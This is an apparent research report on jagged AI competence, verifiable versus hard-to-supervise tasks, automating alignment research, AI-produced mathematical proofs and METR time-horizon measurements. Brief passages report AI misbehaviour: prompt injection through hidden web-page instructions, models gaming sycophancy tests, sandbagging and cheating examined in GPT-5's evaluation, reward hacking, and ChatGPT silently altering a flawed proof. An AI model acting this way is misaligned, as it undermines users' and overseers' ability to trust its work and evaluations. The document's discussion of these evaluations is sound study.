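# Breadth and depth in AI competence, and which parts of alignment research can be automated

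## What breadth, depth and checkability mean, and what alignment researchers do

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks, and increasingly run them as agents that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. A common view is that these models have breadth but lack depth. Breadth means competence across many fields and known techniques, on work that needs no new idea. Depth means sustained work on one hard problem that needs a new idea or a long chain of dependent steps. The mathematician Terence Tao has drawn a similar contrast for mathematics.

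The view matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking whether they do. AI laboratories want to automate this work because AI may soon speed up the development of more capable models, while the people who know how to make such models safe are few and slow by comparison. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in an essay that if safety research stays at human speed, there probably won't be enough time to do it without a deliberate slowdown in AI development.

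A task can be "deep" in several ways, and it can be deep in one way but not another. If models are broad and shallow, we need to know which kinds of depth stop them before we can conclude that AI will take over the routine parts of alignment research, such as running standard experiments and reading the literature, and leave the hard problems to people.

### Four properties of a task

Suppose a doctoral student who studies fish has the age and size of a few hundred fish from one lake and wants a curve that predicts size from age. A standard growth curve will do, and most students in the field could fit one in an afternoon. The student can then test it in a few minutes on fish left out of the fit.

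If the student has to do the same for sixty lakes, the job takes weeks, though no part of it is harder. For a single lake, the student might instead have to derive the curve from differential equations that link growth to food supply. Textbooks explain the method, but few students in the field have mastered it. One who has will still finish in an afternoon. In another lake, no published curve fits, because the fish stop growing every dry season and the published curves don't allow for a pause. Somebody has to think of adding one. An ordinary student could do so within the afternoon, but nobody has before. Finally, the student could use the ordinary curve for the original lake to predict how large the fish will be in 2046. The arithmetic is the same, but nobody can check the answer for twenty years.

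Tasks can vary independently in length, in difficulty, in how novel an idea they need, and in how quickly their results can be checked.

Length is the easiest to measure, because it only requires timing people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its best-known measure on it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise, so a task that takes years of training to learn can count as short. Filan (2026) raised this with a METR researcher in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Multiplying 67 by 34 on paper takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for somebody who knows how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR leaves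 expertise out on purpose, because models could already solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve but still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. METR wanted length to capture what those errands demand, something like the number of actions in a row, although Rein called that notion "mushy".

The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to verify than to solve. Cook (2024) observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that differential equations courses can teach solution techniques without justifying them, because a student can always check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI is tolerable wherever checking its answer takes far less work than finding one.

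In this report, a task is verifiable if a program, proof checker or fixed metric can quickly score its result. A hard-to-supervise task has no such score, so people have to judge whether the work is good, and their judgment is flawed. Many tasks fall in between. A business strategy, for example, can be scored by whether it makes money, but that score comes years later and only once per strategy.

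Novelty has no simple, objective measure. Whether an idea is new depends on what people have already written, and a model that has read most of it may produce an idea that looks new to an expert but comes from an obscure paper.

These properties tend to occur together, which is presumably why people use one word for all of them. A famous open conjecture is difficult, takes years and needs new ideas, but once somebody has written a proof in a formal language, a computer can check whether it is right. A researcher can choose which of five experiments to run next in ten minutes and may never learn whether the choice was a good one. Most people would call the conjecture deeper, but that is weak evidence about which of the two tasks a given AI system can do.

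### Jagged profiles

Researchers who describe what models can do more often use the word "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others, than "broad but shallow", which suggests a modest level of skill across many tasks. The policy researcher Helen Toner gave examples in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. The best models of 2024 got about half the questions right on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, but they struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another example, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. It set prices and took requests from staff, but when somebody offered it $100 for drinks that cost $15, it said it would consider the offer.

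The word "jagged" comes from a field experiment with management consultants. AI help substantially improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar, as *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Good average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well AI will do on a user's next task.

A group at Google DeepMind has turned the metaphor into a number. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from the human average on each task. They subtract it from the model's score *x* and divide by the spread (standard deviation) of human scores:

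*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Morris and colleagues cap *z* at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result can't dominate the others. A model's profile is its list of *z* values, and its jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of that list. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a *z* of 1.99 on a mathematics contest, above the human average, and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, below it, which gives *J* = 1.50. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the values were 2.29 and 0.47, and *J* fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues use them only to show the arithmetic. *J* would be zero for any system that beat people by the same margin at every task, or trailed them by the same margin at every task.

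On this definition, "broad but shallow" means that competence is high on tasks that need wide knowledge and low on tasks that need depth. Testing this claim requires deciding which tasks are deep, and each of the four properties would sort them differently.

A model's profile may be jagged partly because of how developers train it. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how prediction can amount to a skill, using the puzzle of sliding fifteen numbered tiles into order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence, with sixteen symbols for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop at the end, so a small model that predicts the next symbol is predicting the next move.

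What a model learns this way depends on the text and may not be the rule a person would have learned. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem about picking kiwis over three days, for example, included the detail that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Every model the researchers tried did substantially worse with the extra details.

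The second stage is post-training, which shapes the model's skills and behaviour. One post-training method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, depends on checkability. Developers give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, software scores each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The process then repeats with another problem. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this the major new training stage of 2025 and noted that models learn from it to break problems into intermediate steps, which looks to people like reasoning (review excerpted in Willison, 2025).

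A month earlier, Karpathy had named the conditions for this kind of practice in a passage also reproduced by Willison (2025). It must be possible to restart the task, make many attempts, and reward each one. Programming and mathematics meet all these conditions. Choosing a research direction doesn't meet them all, because success is ill-defined and slow to show. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays this example from MIT Technology Review. Toner's example is arranging a summer of camps for two or three children, which isn't intellectually taxing, but it would be quite difficult to write a program that scores the result.

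We would therefore expect AI to be most competent where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar pattern, in which progress sped up on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics. AI laboratories also set out to improve these fields, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from checkability and how much from the laboratories' effort.

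*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the effort explanation. It treats training as a limited budget of adjustments that developers divide among different abilities. If most of the budget keeps going to a few abilities, the gains must be uneven by at least a calculable amount, and a gain in one ability can mean a loss in another. The exception is when abilities share structure, so that practice at one improves the other.

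That exception matters because, if practice on mathematics problems also makes a model better at weighing evidence or planning a study, its weaker skills will improve along with its stronger ones. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies could not show how far this happens, because those studies had tested models in the same fields that the training covered. Their study also compared models in other fields, before and after such training. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are pessimistic about the carry-over and see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

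Checkability is one of several proposed explanations for the jaggedness of AI competence. Toner lists others, including that some tasks depend on knowledge nobody can paste into a model's input, such as which colleague to call when a university's finance portal stops working. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* adds that models don't permanently learn from new tasks. A model that fails at a month-long research project may be unable to tell good research from bad, or it may have lost what it found out in the first week. Morris and colleagues expect the jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system could end it by teaching itself whatever it lacks.

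### The parts of alignment research

Alignment researchers spend much of their day writing code, running models and reading the outputs, like other experimental scientists who work with computers. They also need research taste, which *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. The parts of the field differ in how people can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. The first tries to raise or lower a metric. People judge the second as they judge ordinary science, by experiments and the predictions that follow from them. The third is conceptual, and people can test it only by thinking and arguing about it.

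Building evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do and how it behaves, is laborious. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), and testing better models requires longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, to measure how long people need, would take 3,200 hours of their time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

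Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave before somebody else does. A red-teamer might hide an instruction in a web page, send an agent to read the page, and see whether the agent follows the hidden instruction or its user's instructions. These attacks, called prompt injection, were already an obstacle to the wide use of agents when Toner spoke.

When a test reveals a fault in a model, researchers try to train it away. A typical target is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Researchers measure how often it happens, change the training data or the rewards, train again, and check whether the rate has dropped. Carlsmith counts this as work on improving a number. The number can mislead, because a model that has learned to recognise the test will also score well on it.

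Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some trace, component by component, how a model gets from a question to an answer. Others work from the top down and look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty. Researchers can test both kinds of explanation by their predictions. For example, if a component is responsible for an answer, switching it off should change the answer, and a researcher can try that the same day.

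Scalable oversight research looks for ways to help people, or weaker models, judge work they could not judge unaided. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In another, people and models break a large judgment into small ones. Carlsmith doubts that such methods will always be enough. A crowd of ordinary online workers probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, however finely the task was divided and however well the AIs argued. Carlsmith also thinks the immediate need is only to judge research at the level of the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging research beyond that level.

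Debate began as conceptual work because the models of 2018 were too weak to test it properly. Other conceptual work includes theories of what an agent is, and threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system might come to do serious harm. Some of this work becomes testable later, but until then researchers can evaluate it only by argument. Carlsmith considers humans' record at this rather weak, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy and in attempts to predict the future. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

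A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 included some elements of one. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and also revealed many instances of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A person could inspect the evidence for each of these elements, but would still have to judge whether together they show that the system is safe enough. For this reason, Carlsmith regards a safety case as at least partly conceptual, even when all its evidence comes from experiments.

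## Mathematics: from easy open problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Terence Tao gave one of the strongest statements of the view that AI is broad but shallow in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tao said that AI systems "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth", and that people would have to redesign how they do science to benefit from both. The same month, Tao also called the models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. In September 2024, working with an OpenAI model had felt to Tao like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", as Nicholson (2026) recounts in *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*.

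Tao's claim was about the first stage of work on a new problem, when a mathematician tries the standard methods one by one. In papers good enough for the top journals, those methods typically get about 80% of the way to a solution, and somebody has to invent a technique for the rest. Tao found models roughly as reliable as people at applying standard methods. Once those methods had failed, the models still made suggestions, but following them up often wasted more time than it saved.

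Much of the evidence came from a list of about 1,100 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. By March, AI had helped solve about fifty, and some six hundred were still open. Almost all of the fifty had next to no literature. Erdős had mentioned the problem once or twice, a few people had perhaps tried it casually, and the solution combined an obscure technique with another published result. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) also described the solved problems as minor. When researchers ran models on large parts of the list and counted the failures too, the success rate was 1% or 2% per problem. Most of the solutions that AI found alone came within about a month. Tao knew of three later attempts to run leading models on every problem at once, which produced only small observations and the occasional solution already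 in the literature.

Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, let loose at night in a mountain range full of walls and cliffs. They clear every low wall, including some nobody had noticed were low, but they can't jump partway up a cliff, hold on, and jump again from there. Two people working on a problem keep adjusting a partly successful idea until it works or they know why it can't, but a model starts each session with no memory of the last.

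In a February challenge called First Proof, mathematicians set ten research-level questions that were unlikely to have appeared in training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), models solved more than half of them within a week, with varying amounts of human help.

### Lunt's board games

A few months earlier, the blogger Taylor Lunt had offered an explanation for the lack of depth in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* (2025). Lunt defines shallow thinking as applying existing insights, and deep thinking as searching a huge space of possibilities for new ones. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, did deep thinking, but only during its very expensive training. Lunt argues that a finished language model only applies what it learned in training, so its successors would get better at shallow thinking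 but still do no novel research.

Chess illustrates the distinction. A player has about 35 possible moves each turn, so looking at a move, the reply and the next move means considering more than 42,000 sequences. Good players can look further ahead because they have learned rules of thumb about which lines to ignore, and somebody had to discover those rules.

Lunt tested the idea with the help of friends and family. Six players met in six round-robin tournaments, for a total of 90 matches. Four players were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and one was a program that moved at random. Five people took turns as the sixth player, and none of them played the same game twice. The games were chess, Connect 4, Go on a small board, and a variant of each that Lunt invented so that the models couldn't rely on remembered strategy.

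GPT-5 took all ten points at Connect 4 and its relative, while people took five. At the two Go-like games, each took nine. At chess and its relative, people led by 9.5 to 8. This fits Lunt's prediction that people would do better as the games got more complex, but the evidence is weak because people and GPT-5 played each other only once at each game. Lunt also predicted that models would do worse at the invented games, but they didn't. GPT-5 scored 14 points out of 15 at those and 13 at the classics. This seems to conflict with the claim that models mostly reuse what they remember, although Lunt's explanation is that GPT-5 remembered too little chess to benefit from it.

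The narrower claim that models don't learn as they go has better support. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. By July 2026, they had shown little sign of improving from one game to the next.

### From May to November 2026

The next advance came from Erdős again, but from a problem that plenty of people had cared about. Suppose you want to place points on a flat sheet so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the problem both simple to explain and mathematically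 deep. The model supplied the construction, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

In July the Jacobian conjecture fell. It concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed close to a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed as a whole, so no two points ever land in the same place. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge put the company's model Claude Fable 5 to work on it during the football World Cup final, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* relates.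 The result was a map that sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient reader can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

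Finding such a map is much harder. Tao explained why on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). For formulas of this size, some 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, while each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that the example was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

Mathew told Fortune (2026) that the trouble with current models in pure mathematics is getting the "how" without the "why". In this case, much of the why followed within days. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different roots, any of its three linear factors could have been the original linear polynomial, so the multiplication can't be reversed overall. It can be reversed near any one pair whose linear polynomial and quadratic have no root in common,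 because the linear polynomial's root can still be told apart from the quadratic's after a small change. Multiplication therefore behaves as a counterexample should, but the construction also needs a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Such a slice exists, but Tao could confirm it only by calculation and had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

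September's theorem was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that it reaches infinite speed in finite time. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising way to build such flows, which Tao (2026) summarised on Mastodon. They repeatedly add a small, rapid ripple to an existing flow. The slower flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, at which point they add the next one. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, used this approach with significant AI input to prove blowup for several related equations under a smooth outside force. They published earlier than planned because of outside events.

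On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, also with a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. It also describes the dispute over credit, in which Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method and the agents carried it through, which is a different kind of depth from finding the method. Buckmaster still didn't play down what had happened. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion.

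OpenAI published a large batch of further results in October. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts the number at 706. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a lower count from Quanta of 377, most of them from a single prompt. To compare either count with Tao's 1% or 2%, we would need to know how many problems OpenAI's models tried.

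### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, and it implies the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given size. Tao had told Patel that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure a proof needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams reports that Tao had more recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

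Alpöge's own note is the main account of who did what, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it at length. The note starts from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who had dealt with a version of the hypothesis in which functions take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity can be found by differentiating the function, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 7. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. There they looked at chains of "theta lifts", constructions that carry an object from one part of number theory to another, with each link standing in for a bit of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* links to control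 the primes up to *X*. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and counted tens of such moments.

The note's timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November. Alpöge works for Anthropic and plainly admires Claude, so the note may overstate Claude's contribution. Still, that contribution could hardly have been routine, since nobody writes 17 million lines of proof by hand in six weeks. The number theory blogger Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, thinks that Alpöge has been better than perhaps anyone else at steering AI to new theorems, but can't tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to having access to better models and more computing power.

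Alpöge published no ordinary paper. The proof is a program in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after checking four things that can go wrong with an AI-written proof:

- The formal statement might not mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Here people had written it in advance for Mathlib, Lean's main library, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts had vetted it.
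- The code might not compile. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- The code might prove some other, easier statement. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the one in Mathlib.
- The proof might exploit a bug in Lean. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it too, and two of these come with a proof that they can't accept a false one.

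In a separate check at the University of Waterloo, Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files through Lean's core and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The theorem is therefore true, but people don't yet understand why. Torres relays from Alpöge's note that the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

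A proof checker doesn't guarantee that the explanation accompanying a formal proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. ChatGPT fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof, so anyone who took that as a check of the original would have been misled. They found milder mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. For example, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. They dispute the assumption that Lean had verified the paper, but not the theorem itself.

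### What made the difference

One explanation is that the claim about depth was wrong. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. After the earlier theorems, a sceptic could still say that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replies that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance, so nobody chose it afterwards because a model had solved it. This reply seems hard to rebut as far as length and difficulty are concerned.

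It is less clear how novel these results are. In March Tao had allowed that an AI might get lucky and solve a prestigious problem through a backdoor that everyone had missed. The Riemann proof doesn't look like a backdoor. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on first analysis, it uses the full power of the Langlands program, a web of links between number theory and other fields. But people can't say how many of its ideas are new until they have digested it. The same post covers a second Navier–Stokes proof, by Alpöge and Buckmaster with heavy AI use, which doesn't need the outside force. It computes an approximate solution numerically and then proves that an exact one lies nearby, a strategy that experts had expected to work. The Jacobian counterexample is more clearly novel, because it is small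 enough to understand and nobody had found it before. Lunt's forecast that better models would still do no novel research was wrong.

Massive search can perhaps substitute for mathematical depth, but repeating the same attempt isn't enough. Lunt had argued that new insights require far more computation than a model uses for an ordinary answer, and laboratories have since been willing to pay for it. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work in total. If each attempt at an Erdős problem had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give a 50% chance of solving any given problem on the list. The sweeps that Tao described stopped producing solutions instead, presumably because the chance was near zero for most problems and repeating the attempt didn't raise it. In the Jacobian example, Tao's count makes a blind search through coefficients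 hopeless. A search through ideas might have worked, but the model would need good judgment about which ideas to try, and that judgment is much of what people mean by mathematical depth.

It seems more likely that checking made search cumulative. Tao's jumping machines had nowhere to hold on, but once Lean has accepted a lemma, an agent can build on it a week later or hand it to another agent. Neither agent needs to remember how the lemma was proved. Checking also helps explain how a proof could reach 17 million lines. If one line in a million contained an undetected mistake, the proof would have about 17 mistakes, any of which could invalidate it. Reliable checks also make mathematics good training material, for the reasons Karpathy gave.

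This explanation has limits. The counterexamples of May and July didn't depend on Lean. People could read and check the unit distance proof, and the Jacobian map can be checked with a short calculation. So a formal proof checker isn't essential, although some reliable check was available every time. An agent also can't learn from Lean whether a failed approach was nearly right, or which lemma to try next. Alpöge provided some of that guidance for the Riemann proof.

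All of these problems had results that could be checked, so mathematics alone can't show how much the checking mattered. The theorems do show that AI can complete some long, very difficult and at least somewhat novel tasks when the results can be checked. Williams raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding.

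### Choosing the question

People had posed all four of the famous problems, and mathematicians already agreed that they mattered. Mathew, not Claude, thought of trying the Jacobian conjecture. A mathematician who starts a new line of work has no list of problems already known to matter and has to guess which questions will be worth the effort.

A famous problem is often valuable for what mathematicians learn while working on it, rather than for the answer. Tao (2026) made this point about Navier–Stokes on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their fluid simulations work, and a proof either way wouldn't change those simulations much. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would settle the problem without teaching mathematicians much. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he had urged colleagues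 to start asking what their field's goals and values are, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

Judging which ideas are worth pursuing is also harder to train than proving theorems. Tao's example in the Patel interview was Darwin, who didn't know how heredity worked and had to persuade other scientists that somebody would eventually find out. Scientists were right to take the theory seriously despite this gap, but Tao didn't know how to turn such a judgment into a score precise enough for reinforcement learning.

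## Long software tasks and judgment tasks: METR's time horizons

Software is better than mathematics for measuring how long a task a model can handle, because METR can hire people to do the same tasks as the models and time them. Mathematics is a poor field for this, since nobody knows how many hours a person would need to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains what counts as a long task. A typical multi-hour task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them and finish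 in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is therefore a long chain of dependent steps, which is part of what people mean by depth.

### From human times to a horizon

For most tasks, METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience and records how long their successful attempts take. It combines the times with a geometric mean, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The model gets six separate attempts at each task. METR's reviewers check these attempts for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

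METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. If *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. For other task lengths, the odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are easier to work with. Under this formula, they equal (*h* / *t*) to the power *β*.

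Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and *β* is 1. (METR estimates *β* from each model's results, but 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.) The odds of success are then 16 hours divided by the length of the task. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the model's 80% horizon is 4 hours. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so its 99% horizon is about ten minutes. If *β* were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be only 1 hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

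METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length describes the tasks as a group, and an agent's chance of success can differ from one task to another. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length made these tasks hard, we would expect mixed results on nearly all of them.

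The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) drops this assumption and recomputes the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because short tasks have a lot of overhead. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that many spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

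### The November 2026 update

By the start of 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The larger suite was soon too easy for the next model as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the forecast much too conservative. The table gives Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6 and METR's January estimates for the earlier models.

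| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper end of the interval is three to four and a half times the lower end for the first four models, and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. When a model solves nearly every task, the position of the curve depends on a few failures. Choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were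 unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published its answer to this problem, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the main results: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

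The 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast for the end of the year was about forty hours, or one work week. Time horizons are doubling about every 110 days. In January METR had found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so growth has been about as fast as before. METR's original paper found a much longer doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

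As a rough check, going from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to forty hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about ten and a half months. METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, so the trend should have reached about a forty-hour work week by November 2026.

The forty-hour figure is still much less certain than the figures for 2025. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. A systematic error in those estimates would shift the horizons of all the newest models together, and running the models more often wouldn't reveal it.

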